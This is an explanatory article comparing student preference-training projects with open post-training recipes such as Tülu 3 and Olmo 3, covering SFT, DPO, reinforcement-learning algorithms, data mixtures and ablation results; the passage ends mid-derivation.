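# How far toy preference-training pipelines convey production post-training

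## What class projects train and what open recipes train

Post-training turns a pretrained language model into an assistant. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token, a word or a piece of one, over a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues text but does not dependably answer questions. Developers then train it further on smaller, more deliberately chosen data until it follows instructions, refuses some requests and solves problems more reliably. Preference training is the part of post-training that learns from comparisons. A person or a model judges two answers to the same prompt, and training makes answers like the better one more likely.

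Students often learn post-training by building a toy pipeline, meaning a class or self-study project that runs preference training on a model of about one billion parameters (adjustable numbers) or fewer, with one GPU or a small budget. Companies that sell assistants train much larger models and publish little about how they do it. The nearest public counterpart is the open recipe, a post-training procedure released with its data, code, settings and intermediate models. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, has released three well-documented ones: Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3. How much of what students learn from a toy pipeline applies to production depends first on what each pipeline trains, on which data and at what cost.

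### The working parts

Nearly every pipeline begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce good example responses to a set of prompts. SFT uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, but computes it only on the response tokens. People write some of the examples, and stronger models write many more. SFT teaches the model a response format and style, but doesn't show it its own mistakes.

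Preference data fills that gap. A preference pair consists of a prompt *x* and two responses, one chosen (*y*<sub>*w*</sub>, for winner) and one rejected (*y*<sub>*l*</sub>, for loser). Most methods use the Bradley–Terry model to turn these comparisons into numbers. Under this model, every response has a hidden reward, and the probability that a judge prefers one response to another is σ(the first response's reward minus the second's), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range 0 to 1. Equal rewards give an even chance, a gap of one point gives 73 per cent, and a gap of two points gives 88 per cent.

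A reward model is a language model fitted to this assumption. Developers usually take the SFT model, swap its final layer for one that puts out a single number, and train it so that chosen responses score above rejected ones:

$$\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

The formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so a score's absolute level has no meaning and scores on different prompts are not comparable. Beginners tend to discover this when they average scores across prompts.

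Once a reward model exists, the natural next step is to train the language model to score highly on it. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, and the staff of a Stanford course who wrote a half-billion-parameter class project write down the same objective for this step, so the mathematics at least does not separate the toy from the recipe:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

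In the first term, π with subscript θ is the model in training. It writes a response *y* to the prompt, the reward model scores the response, and training raises the average score. In the second term, π with subscript "ref" is the reference model, normally the SFT model from before this stage. KL divergence measures how far the trained model's output distribution has moved from the reference. It is the average, over the trained model's own responses, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for each response, and it is zero when the models agree. Because of this averaging, the penalty is heavier for writing things the reference would almost never write than for no longer writing things the reference writes.

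The coefficient β sets how heavily the objective penalizes moving away from the reference model. For a fixed reward function, the ideal solution multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. One extra point of reward multiplies a response's relative odds by about 2.7 when β is 1 and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

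Training includes a KL penalty because the reward model makes mistakes. The reward model's score, called the proxy reward, stands in for a better measure of quality, the gold reward, which developers cannot practically consult at every step. Past some point, raising the proxy reward further lowers true quality. Researchers call this overoptimization, and the penalty delays it.

OpenAI used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm, for this step in InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose sequence of SFT and preference training became the starting point for later recipes. In each round, the current model generates a batch of responses and the reward model scores them. A separate value model predicts the expected score, and the gap between the actual and expected scores (the advantage) determines whether the update raises or lowers the probability of the tokens in that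 response. PPO also clips the update, so once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction from its value at the start of the round, the algorithm stops rewarding further movement in that direction. Running PPO in full means keeping up to four networks in memory, which is one reason small projects avoid it.

Two simpler algorithms drop the value model. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) samples several responses to one prompt and compares each response's reward with the average of the others. If four responses earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, their advantages are 1, −1/3, −1/3 and −1/3. Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) similarly compares each response with the mean of its group, and usually divides by the group's spread. Neither learns from a group whose responses all earn the same reward.

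The reward can come from a program instead of a trained model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the response, for instance by comparing a final number with the known answer, and gives a fixed reward if it passes. This suits mathematics, code and instructions such as "answer in exactly three paragraphs", but not essays.

### Direct preference optimization

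Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, reaches the KL-penalized objective without a separate reward model and without sampling any responses during training. The derivation starts from the ideal solution above and reads it backwards. If the ideal model is the reference multiplied by the exponential of reward over β, then the reward must equal β times the log-ratio between the ideal model and the reference, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Put that expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and the constant cancels, since both responses answer the same prompt. What remains is a loss on preference pairs alone:

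$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

The first fraction compares the chosen response's probability under the model in training with its probability under the reference. The second does the same for the rejected response. Their difference, times β, is the margin, which corresponds to the reward gap in Bradley–Terry. As in a binary classifier, the function σ turns the margin into a predicted probability, here that the judge preferred the chosen response. The negative logarithm makes the loss larger when that probability is low.

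At the first step the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1, the margin is 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Students can check their code against this value. Suppose that with β at 0.1 training raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 5 and lowers that of the rejected one by 5. The margin is then 1 and the loss about 0.31. Over a response of 200 tokens, an increase of 5 amounts to only about 2.5 per cent more probability per token. With a smaller β, the loss flattens out only after a larger shift, so the model can move further from its reference, as in the reinforcement-learning objective.

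A β value chosen for one algorithm can't be reused directly in another. In early trials on one dataset, Lambert and colleagues ran PPO with β at 0.0325 and 0.05, ordinary DPO at 0.1, and length-normalized DPO at values from 2 to 15, of which they chose 5. Length-normalized DPO divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in its response, so for two 100-token responses, a β of 5 has the same effect as 0.05 in the standard loss. If a student copies the value 5 from the recipe into a standard DPO script, training will barely change the model.

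### What students run

The smallest exercise in common use comes with Hugging Face's TRL, an open library for this kind of training. It starts from the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, already tuned on film reviews. The model continues a review from its first few words, a classifier trained to recognise positive reviews supplies the reward, and PPO trains the model to write more positive continuations. The exercise uses no preference pairs, and its reward model was trained on star ratings instead. The task has only one dimension, sentiment, and anyone can judge success by reading ten outputs.

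Stanford's deep reinforcement learning course, CS224R, comes closer to a real pipeline. *RL Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, the handout for its spring 2025 default project, requires every student to start from Qwen 2.5 0.5B Base, a half-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, with a grade penalty for using a different one. Students write three training stages themselves. They run SFT on SmolTalk, a collection of chat responses from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and then DPO on UltraFeedback, a public preference set of about 64,000 prompts with model-written responses and model-given ratings. For RLOO, they first train a reward model on the same preference data. They then send responses to a 70-billion-parameter reward model hosted by Nvidia and count how often their model beats Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of the same size. The staff expect it to win at least 60 per cent of the time.

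The project has a second track with a checkable reward. In the number puzzle Countdown, the model must combine a few given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, such as making 35 from 3, 5 and 20. Students first train the model on worked solutions, then use RLOO with a program that checks its answers as the reward. For DPO on this task, they build their own pairs by sampling two responses from their SFT model, labeling them with the program, and discarding ties. These pairs are on-policy data, meaning the responses come from the model being trained, whereas UltraFeedback's come from other models. Each student receives 100 dollars of cloud credit to cover both homework and the project, which the staff estimate buys more than 200 GPU-hours.

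On the 2026 course page for Stanford's *CS 224R Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the staff note that they have adjusted the project. Li's student report, *Adaptive Curriculum Learning for RLOO on Countdown*, describes the new default sequence as SFT, then IPO, then RLOO, all on Countdown. IPO is a relative of DPO that pulls the margin toward a fixed target, 1/(2β), whereas DPO always rewards a larger margin. Li ran everything on a single A10G, a GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory, and a run of 500 RLOO steps took about six and a half hours. The shorter comparison runs had 300 steps, each with four prompts and eight responses per prompt, so the model learned from only 9,600 responses in the RLOO stage.

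This sequence has the same outline as a modern recipe: imitation, preferences, then reinforcement learning on a checkable task. But both later stages serve one narrow puzzle, so the pipeline does not have to preserve general conversation or refusals while improving arithmetic. That balancing takes up much of the work in a production recipe. In the 2025 version, students could instead train on general instructions, but from one preference dataset, as Hellman did with UltraFeedback in *Leveraging RL to Improve LLM Response Generation*.

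Ohio State University's language-modelling course gives its students the data of an open recipe. *CSE 5525 (Spring 2026) Default Final Project* (2026) starts every team from Llama-3.2-1B, Meta's one-billion-parameter model, and requires SFT on the mixture that Ai2 assembled for Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, followed by DPO on the preference mixture that Ai2 made for its own one-billion-parameter OLMo 2. Teams then compare the model before and after DPO on four fixed tests of instruction-following, safety, grade-school mathematics and code. Reinforcement learning with a checkable reward is an optional extension. Students send their jobs to Tinker, a training service from Thinking Machines Lab, instead of running GPUs themselves. Tinker charges by the million tokens, and each student has 250 dollars of credit. Of the toy pipelines described here, this one uses data most like that of production, although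 a student on this budget has a strong incentive to train on only a sample of the mixture.

The compulsory alignment assignment in Stanford's course on building language models from scratch, *CS336 Assignment 5 (alignment)* (2025), contains no preference data. Students take Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B, which Alibaba had already pretrained on synthetic mathematics, and improve it on competition problems by three methods: SFT on reasoning written out by DeepSeek's R1 model, expert iteration (sample many solutions, keep the correct ones, fine-tune on those) and GRPO. New York University's *Building LLM Reasoners Assignment 3* (2026) is a modified version of this assignment with SFT and GRPO.

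The CS336 staff keep SFT and reinforcement learning separate because, in their experience, models of this size are too small to show an effect from combining the two, whereas every open recipe combines stages. The staff also admit that they chose their prompt format for teaching purposes, because accuracy then climbs visibly within a short run. Other researchers had found that the same model, given only the question, scores about as well from the start as it does with the course's format after more than a hundred steps of reinforcement learning. The learning curve students see is real, but part of the climb comes from the model recovering from an unfamiliar prompt.

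The optional part, Stanford's *CS336 Assignment 5 Supplement (alignment)* (2025), is not a toy by the definition above, since it trains the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the same base model as the smallest Tülu 3. Students fine-tune on about 200,000 conversations with added safety examples, for which the staff budget 24 hours on an Nvidia H100 GPU. They then run DPO for one pass over Anthropic's human-labelled Helpful and Harmless pairs, with a suggested β of 0.1 and batch size of 64. The DPO setup uses two GPUs, one for the model in training and one for the frozen reference. To fit the hardware, the staff cut SFT training sequences to 512 tokens and replace the usual optimizer in DPO with one that needs less memory. A student with these GPUs can therefore start from the same base model as an open recipe, but the training procedure is still much simpler.

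### Low-rank adapters and full fine-tuning

Ohio State uses Tinker, which trains low-rank adapters and leaves the original weights unchanged, whereas Ai2 trained Tülu 3 by full fine-tuning, which can change every weight. In a weight matrix W with 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, full fine-tuning can alter all 4.2 million entries. With an adapter, the model uses W + BA instead, where B has 2,048 rows and, say, 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 2,048 columns. Training changes only A and B, which together hold 65,536 numbers, about 1.6 per cent as many as W. The 16 is the adapter's rank, which caps the number of independent directions in which training can change what the matrix does.

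Training only an adapter saves a lot of memory, since the optimizer keeps running statistics only for the adapter, and a service can load one frozen base model for many customers. But it also limits how much the model can learn. Counting bits suggests that this limit matters more in SFT than in preference training. A preference label picks one of two responses and so carries at most one bit, which means the 271,409 labels in the preference mixture for the 8B Tülu model carry at most 271,409 bits, far less than a set of adapters can store. SFT trains the model to reproduce whole responses, hundreds of tokens each, across nearly a million prompts, and a small adapter may well lack the capacity for that. This argument rests on counting rather than measurement, and it ignores the fact that in DPO the text of both responses also shapes the update.

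Toy runs are hard to compare with the published recipe because they differ from it in several ways at once. A team that runs Tülu's data on Llama-3.2-1B through Tinker changes the model's size, the amount of data and, by training an adapter, how freely the weights can move. If DPO then changes the model less than in the published recipe, any of the three could be the reason, since an adapter also holds the model near its starting point, regardless of β. Ohio State lists the effect of adapter rank and placement as an optional extension, and its SFT starter code supports both adapters and full fine-tuning, so a careful team with its own GPU can separate the causes.

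### What the open recipes run

Tülu 3 is a recipe that Ai2 applied to Meta's Llama 3.1 base models at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. After a long stage of data collection, the models are trained with SFT, then length-normalized DPO, then RLVR. The developers drew 939,344 SFT prompts from a pool of more than 23 million. They used 271,409 preference pairs for the 8B model and 334,302 for the 70B model, with GPT-4o as the LLM judge, meaning a language model instructed to rate or compare responses. The class projects take their SFT and preference data from whatever public sets are at hand, whereas Tülu 3 selects both to target the same list of skills.

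The final runs were short. For the 8B model, SFT took 6 hours on 32 GPUs and DPO took 10 hours on 8 GPUs, a total of 272 GPU-hours. The RLVR stage ran for about 65 hours on 8 GPUs, using nearly twice as many GPU-hours as SFT and DPO combined. At 70B, SFT took 50 hours on 64 GPUs, and DPO took another 19 hours on the same number.

OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 apply the same order of stages to Ai2's own base models, whose pretraining data Ai2 also publishes. OLMo 2 comes in sizes from 1 to 32 billion parameters. Olmo 3, released in November 2025, comes in 7 and 32 billion and adds a version that writes out long reasoning before it answers. The table compares them with the class projects. Dashes mark missing figures.

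| Pipeline | Parameters | Stages | Examples | Source of labels or rewards | Hardware and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 on film reviews | 124 million | SFT on reviews, PPO | Openings of up to 25,000 reviews | Sentiment classifier | One GPU |
| CS224R, 2025 (Stanford) | 0.5 billion | SFT, then DPO or RLOO | About 64,000 UltraFeedback prompts, plus Countdown | LLM judge, student's reward model, program | Over 200 GPU-hours of credit per student |
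| CS224R, 2026 (Li) | 0.5 billion | SFT, IPO, RLOO | Countdown only | Program | One A10G, about 6.5 hours for RLOO |
| *CSE 5525*, 2026 | 1 billion | SFT, DPO, optional RLVR | Drawn from Ai2's mixtures | Ai2's preference labels | 250 dollars of Tinker credit per student |
| CS336, compulsory (Stanford) | 1.5 billion | SFT, expert iteration, GRPO, each separately | Competition mathematics | Program | — |
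| CS336, optional (Stanford) | 8 billion | SFT, DPO | About 200,000 conversations, plus Anthropic's pairs | Human annotators | 24 H100-hours for SFT, two GPUs for DPO |
| Tülu 3 8B (Lambert and colleagues) | 8 billion | SFT, DPO, RLVR | 939,344 prompts, 271,409 pairs | GPT-4o, program | 32 GPUs for 6 hours, 8 for 10 hours, 8 for about 65 hours |
| Tülu 3 70B (Lambert and colleagues) | 70 billion | SFT, DPO, RLVR | 939,344 prompts, 334,302 pairs | GPT-4o, program | 64 GPUs for 50 hours (SFT) and 19 hours (DPO) |
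| OLMo 2 | 1 to 32 billion | SFT, DPO, RLVR | — | LLM judges, programs | — |
| Olmo 3 | 7 and 32 billion | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning | — | LLM judges, programs | — |

The credit given to one CS224R student buys about as many GPU-hours as the final SFT and DPO runs of Tülu 3 8B combined, though on weaker machines, and the credit must also cover homework. The published hours count only the runs that produced the released models. Before those runs, Lambert and colleagues trained on a series of SFT mixtures, repeated SFT with five random seeds at 8B, tried eleven combinations of algorithm and settings for preference training, and compared more than a dozen preference mixtures. A student's budget has to cover the search for a good setup as well as the final run, and it usually allows very little search. A student who finds that DPO "does not work" is therefore comparing one of their first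 few attempts with a recipe chosen after dozens.

### How far an open recipe stands in for production

No company behind a leading assistant has described its post-training in as much detail as Ai2 did for Tülu 3. In November 2024, Lambert and colleagues found that none of the top fifty models on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between anonymous models, had released its post-training data. Ohio State's course staff tell students that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini "likely follow a similar pipeline". That qualified claim is reasonable, since companies' technical reports describe SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning in general terms, and Ai2 built Tülu 3 partly from those descriptions.

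Tülu 3 and Meta's own post-trained models start from the same Llama 3.1 base models and differ in post-training. On the average of Ai2's twelve development benchmarks, Tülu 3 scores 65.1 against 62.9 for Meta's version at 8B, and 76.2 against 74.1 at 70B. At 405B, on a slightly different set, it scores 80.7 against Meta's 79.0, with OpenAI's GPT-4o of November 2024 at 81.6. These averages somewhat overstate Tülu's performance, since the developers used the same benchmarks to choose their data. Even allowing for this, the results also place the recipe in the same class as commercial procedures of its time. Similar scores do not show that the procedures were alike, though, and in several respects they probably were not.

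The open recipe relies on closed models. GPT-4o wrote many of Tülu's SFT responses and judged its preference pairs, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the Python solutions. A company training its strongest model has no stronger model to learn from. It must get its labels from paid experts, its users or the model's own earlier versions, and the errors in those labels will differ from the errors of an outside model used as a judge. Companies also see how millions of people use their products. Ai2 had WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots, which is a good substitute for users' prompts but not for their reactions.

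Budget also shaped the choice of algorithm. Lambert and colleagues adopted length-normalized DPO for its simplicity and speed, over what they call more costly investigations into reinforcement learning. In their early trial, the best DPO setting averaged 57.3, against 55.5 for the better PPO setting and 55.7 for the SFT model before either. But they tried six settings of length-normalized DPO and only two of PPO. In a later and closer comparison, they trained the reward model only once and did not try to improve it. A small team can use the result to decide what to try first, but it is weak evidence about what a laboratory with a standing reward-model group would find. The open recipes therefore document little about the part of production that optimizes hard against a learned reward.

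Tülu 3 also targets specific skills: knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding, instruction-following, chat and safety. It does not cover long tasks in which a model uses tools over many steps. Its developers had to respect licences, and they left out a well-known set of shared ChatGPT conversations, along with a strong preference dataset that drew on it, because the legal status of those conversations was doubtful. A company with its own data faces different constraints.

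## Data mixtures, training stages and repeated rounds

Students in a class project usually receive a ready-made dataset, whereas the developers of an open recipe start from a list of skills and keep changing the data until the model has them. For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues first trained Llama 3.1 on the mixture from their previous recipe, Tülu 2, and identified the skills in which it lagged behind the leading models. For each of those skills they trained a specialist model on a separate mixture, ignoring its scores on everything else. The mathematics specialist, for example, gave a rough upper bound on how well a model trained on their data could do in mathematics. They then merged the specialist mixtures and kept adding and dropping datasets to bring the general model closer to those bounds.

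### Assembling the SFT mixture

Lambert and colleagues had 23 million candidate prompts, 94 per cent of them from OpenMathInstruct 2, a set of synthetic mathematics problems. A student who combined all the candidates would train mostly on mathematics. Lambert and colleagues kept only 50,000 of the 22 million OpenMathInstruct 2 prompts. In their final mixture, mathematics makes up about 36 per cent of the prompts, code 15, general conversation 12, safety 12, knowledge 11, other languages 11 and precise instruction-following 3.

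Public data did not cover every skill well, so the developers had GPT-4o write more. A model that gets the same request thousands of times tends to fall into a few repetitive patterns, so they added a different persona to each request. Each persona was a short description of a person, such as a machine-learning researcher who works on neural networks, and the developers took about 250,000 of them from a public collection. This gave them about 220,000 mathematics problems, 35,000 Python tasks and 29,980 prompts with checkable constraints. The constrained prompts cover the 25 constraint types in IFEval, a benchmark in which a program checks whether a response obeys its instructions.

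Training prompts that repeat test questions inflate test scores, so the developers searched for overlap. They counted a test question as leaked if more than half of its tokens (words or word-pieces) fell in runs of eight that also appeared in a single training prompt, and a dataset as contaminated if it leaked more than 2 per cent of any benchmark. They discarded every dataset that overlapped with the benchmarks they were saving for the end. If a dataset overlapped with a benchmark they used during development, they dropped the dataset when the model did well enough without it and otherwise removed only the matching prompts. NuminaMath-TIR, a set of competition problems with worked solutions, lost 11.3 per cent of its entries. Scores fell slightly after each round of cleaning. Class projects face the same problem. The original UltraFeedback contains questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark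 of common misconceptions, so a student who trains on that version and reports TruthfulQA is partly testing on the training set.

The proportions also depend on how the code averages the loss. Suppose a batch holds one response of 100 tokens and one of 900. If the code averages over all tokens, the long response carries 90 per cent of the weight. To save memory, small projects often use gradient accumulation, which processes the batch in pieces and adds up the results. If each piece holds one response and the code averages within each piece first, the two responses carry equal weight. Lambert and colleagues found this problem in a widely used library when models trained with their own code scored below models trained elsewhere. They switched to summing the loss, so that every token counts equally. A student who halves the piece size to fit a small GPU may therefore change the effective mixture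 without changing the data.

### Removing one source at a time

After settling on the mixture, Lambert and colleagues retrained the 8B model four times, leaving out a different data source each time (an ablation). The table gives the average over their twelve development benchmarks and the scores that changed most. GSM8K contains grade-school math word problems, and MATH contains competition problems. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often an LLM judge prefers the model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's, corrected for length. The safety score averages six tests of whether the model refuses harmful requests, two of which also check that it answers harmless ones. The last two columns show benchmarks that the developers did not look at while building the mixture.

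| SFT mixture, 8B | Average | GSM8K | MATH | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Safety | IFEval-OOD (unseen) | DeepMind Mathematics (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 60.1 | 76.2 | 31.5 | 72.8 | 12.4 | 93.1 | 17.6 | 32.3 |
| Without mathematics data | 58.2 | 64.1 | 23.5 | 70.6 | 12.0 | 93.5 | 18.3 | 23.3 |
| Without persona data | 58.6 | 76.8 | 30.1 | 53.6 | 13.5 | 93.9 | 18.0 | 31.8 |
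| Without safety data | 58.0 | 76.9 | 32.6 | 71.0 | 12.4 | 74.7 | 17.6 | 32.6 |
| Without WildChat | 58.9 | 75.8 | 31.8 | 70.1 | 7.5 | 95.2 | 20.8 | 31.2 |

The skills were largely separable. Without the mathematics data, GSM8K fell by 12.1 points and MATH by 8.0, together about nine-tenths of the total drop. Without the safety data, the safety score fell by 18.4 points, while none of the other eleven benchmarks fell by more than 2. A developer can therefore repair one weakness by adding data for it, with only modest damage elsewhere, which makes the skill-by-skill method workable.

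Removing the persona data lowered the IFEval score from 72.8 to 53.6, although only about 3 per cent of the mixture consists of persona prompts with constraints. The developers wrote a second test, IFEval-OOD, with 52 other constraints, to find out whether the model had learned to follow precise instructions or only the 25 kinds in IFEval. The model without persona data scored 18.0 on it, against 17.6 for the full mixture, so the 19-point gain did not carry over to new constraints. The gain from the mathematics data carried over much better, since removing that data also lowered the score on DeepMind Mathematics, a benchmark the developers had kept aside, by 9 points.

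The persona data also included about two-thirds of all the mathematics prompts, yet removing it raised the GSM8K score slightly and lowered the MATH score by only 1.4 points. Lambert and colleagues write that GSM8K fell, but it rose in their own figures. The remaining public mathematics data was apparently enough for most of the gain, so the benefit of a source depends on what else is in the mixture.

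Including WildChat, a collection of real conversations, raised AlpacaEval 2 by 4.9 points but lowered the safety score by 2.1. As the developers trained on larger samples of the mixture, most scores rose but TruthfulQA fell. Small shifts like these need careful interpretation because training is noisy. Five random seeds at 8B gave averages from 59.8 to 60.1, so the ablations' drops of 1.2 to 2.1 in the average are larger than seed noise, even though the full-mixture figure comes from the best of the five seeds. At 70B, three seeds ranged from 70.0 to 72.6, a wider gap than any 8B ablation produced, so a single pair of 70B runs could not have shown whether a data source helps.

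### Why one dataset hides the trade-offs

A project with one dataset and one measure of success cannot run this experiment. A Stanford student who fine-tunes on SmolTalk can remove a fifth of the examples, but that mostly tests the effect of quantity. If the model's arithmetic gets worse, its win rate over general prompts may not change.

Published research on small models can have the same design. *IPO* (2025), which does not use the IPO loss that Stanford's students implement, starts from Llama 3.2 1B and runs SFT on one dataset, Dolly-15k. The model then generates four responses to each prompt and is used as a preference classifier to score them, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. This is a reasonable way to compare sources of labels, because everything else stays fixed. It can't show how adding safety data affects mathematical ability, because the training data has no separate safety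 or mathematics component.

Ohio State's project comes closer, because its students draw on a mixture and report four separate tests, but compute limits what they can run. The final SFT run for Tülu 3 8B used 192 GPU-hours, so the full model and four ablations would take about 960. If compute scales in proportion to the number of parameters, the same five runs at one billion parameters would take about 120 GPU-hours on the same hardware, before any preference training. A team would have enough compute for this only if it trained on a sample of the mixture.

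The starting model can also hide the effect of the fine-tuning data. When Lambert and colleagues trained different base models on the same SFT mixture, Llama 3.1 8B scored 31.5 on MATH, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 49.4 and Qwen 2.5 Math 7B scored 56.4. Switching from Llama to the general Qwen model added 18 points, more than twice the effect of all the mathematics data in the mixture. When a student fine-tunes a Qwen base model, much of the performance they credit to their own training may come from Alibaba's pretraining data.

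### What each stage takes from the one before

Ai2 runs SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order, and each later stage builds on the one before. The SFT model provides the starting weights for DPO, the frozen reference in the DPO loss, and some of the responses in the preference pairs. The DPO model then provides the starting weights and the reference for reinforcement learning. Ai2 also used the preference data again, to train a reward model. This model gave no rewards in RLVR, but its weights initialized PPO's value model. In a comparison on GSM8K, this worked better than initializing the value model from the DPO model.

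Because the stages share a model and a supply of prompts, the best choice for one stage can be wrong for the pipeline as a whole. Of five chat templates (the markers that separate the user's text from the model's), the one that worked best for SFT put an end-of-text token after each assistant message. The developers rejected it because it risked inconsistent generation in later stages. They also stopped adding SFT data while scores were still rising, because they had set aside the other prompts for preference training. The right data for a stage depends on what the model can already do. At 405 billion parameters, SFT and DPO alone left little room to improve on GSM8K, so the developers dropped it from the RLVR data. They also dropped constraint-following data, which had not helped much in early runs, and trained on MATH alone.

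Starting RLVR from a DPO model can improve test results even when it doesn't raise training reward. On GSM8K, Lambert and colleagues ran PPO from an experimental DPO model and from the weaker SFT model it was trained from, using the same answer-checking program and the same four values of β. Both starting points reached the same level of training reward. The runs from the SFT model moved further from their starting point at a given β, as measured by KL divergence. The stronger starting model usually gave better results on the test set.

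KL is measured from each run's own starting model, so the figure for the run that started from the DPO model excludes the distance DPO had already covered. This accounts for some of the gap in KL between the runs. The test scores are better evidence for keeping DPO, though they come from one task and one pair of models. A plausible explanation is that a model which already solves many of the problems gets rewards for reasoning it uses regularly, while a weaker model earns its first rewards on lucky or odd solutions and then learns to repeat them. The experiment does not test that explanation.

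Later stages can also undo some earlier gains. At 8B, the safety score fell from 93.1 after SFT to 87.2 after DPO and 85.5 after RLVR, although the overall average rose. Some individual RLVR runs reached 89.4 on GSM8K, above the released model's 87.6, but tended to do worse on other benchmarks. As a form of early stopping, the developers saved a checkpoint every 100 steps and released the one with the best combined results on MATH and IFEval.

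*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar account of the stages. It reports that the version that reasons at length improved after each of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. It credits preference training with improving the model's reasoning beyond what SFT alone provides, and says that it "primes the model for effective reinforcement learning". The gains at each stage are consistent with the priming claim but do not prove it, because reinforcement learning might have produced the same final model without DPO. Testing the claim requires a run that skips DPO, as in Ai2's earlier experiment on GSM8K. For the version that answers directly, preference training also teaches shorter answers, which reinforcement learning then has to preserve.

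Ai2 began preparing Olmo 3 for post-training in the last part of pretraining, which includes instruction data and written-out reasoning. The team judged candidate data for that part partly by how well the resulting model responded to post-training. To let researchers study how pretraining data affects reinforcement learning, Ai2 also released models that go straight to that stage from the base model, skipping SFT and DPO. Stanford's CS336 students do something similar when they run GRPO directly on Qwen 2.5 Math, but Alibaba has not published that model's pretraining data.

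Ai2 also ran each stage several times. For the 32B model, it ran SFT at four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours, or about 37,000 GPU-hours in total. The team then spent another 12 hours evaluating the results, merging models and confirming which one to use next. Ettinger and colleagues explain that they ran the stages repeatedly because the theory of post-training, especially of reinforcement learning, is too undeveloped to predict good settings for a new base model. After the first release, the team continued the best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, about 113,000 GPU-hours, to produce Olmo 3.1 Think.

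### Repeated rounds at Meta

Meta's reports describe post-training as a loop. The current model writes responses, people or models judge them, and training runs again on the new data.

In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta repeated its training loop as human preference annotations arrived. Each new batch let it train a better reward model and collect more prompts. Meta then used rejection sampling, in which the model writes several responses to a prompt, the reward model picks the best, and the next model trains on that response as in SFT. The early versions used only this method. After the fourth version, Meta also ran PPO on each rejection-sampled model before sampling again. Only the largest model, at 70 billion parameters, generated these responses, and the smaller models trained on its output. A student who fine-tunes a released 7B chat model therefore starts from one trained partly to imitate a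 model ten times its size.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six such rounds. In each round, annotators first talk with the latest models and compare two responses at each turn, usually from models with different training data or recipes. Meta trains the reward model on all the preference data collected so far. The best model from the previous round, or the best one for a particular skill, generates between 10 and 30 responses to each prompt, and the reward model selects one for the new SFT set. After SFT, Meta runs DPO on only the most recent batches of preference data, because the responses in them are most like the current model's. As the model improves, Meta gives the annotators harder prompts.

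According to Meta, SFT starts from the pretrained model, so improvements seem to pass from one round to the next mainly through the data. Developers can therefore correct problems in the data before the next round. In the early rounds, the data contained too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies, and Meta wrote rules to filter them out or rebalance them. If each model instead continued from the previous one's weights, later training would have to undo such habits.

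In rejection sampling, the model generates the candidate responses itself, so it can learn only from the selection among them. Choosing one out of K conveys at most log₂ K bits, which is 3.3 bits for 10 candidates and 4.9 for 30. If the judge can't tell a good response from a bad one, the model is just training on its own output. Meta ran into this problem with code. The 8B and 70B models improved a great deal when they trained on data from a larger model, but the 405B model gained nothing from its own data and sometimes got worse. Meta then had the model write unit tests for its solutions, ran both, and returned the errors to the model for correction. About 20 per cent of the solutions were wrong at first but corrected in this step. Only dialogues that passed every check went into SFT.

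### Recipes that iterate in 2025 and 2026

*SIRI* (2025) sorts earlier methods that use this loop by what they do with the generated data. Some fine-tune only on the good responses, as rejection sampling does. Others turn the responses into preference pairs for DPO, either by adding new pairs to the dataset every round or by pairing a fixed human-written chosen response with a newly generated rejected response each round.

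*DRIFT* (2025), which learns from signs of dissatisfaction in real conversations, runs DPO repeatedly on Alibaba's 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Instruct. Each iteration starts from the previous checkpoint and uses newly generated pairs, with β fixed at 0.1. It makes only one pass over the new pairs to limit overfitting, whereas a student with one fixed dataset often makes three or more.

Continuing from the previous model changes what β means. *SAEExplainer* (2026) trains a model to explain the internal features of other language models with two rounds of DPO. In the first, the reference is the SFT model. In the second, the first-round model writes the responses for new pairs and also becomes the reference. Recall that the ideal solution multiplies each response's probability under the reference by exp(reward/β). If the reward stays the same, two rounds with a reset reference give

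$$\pi_2(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_1(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y|x)\,e^{2r(x,y)/\beta}$$

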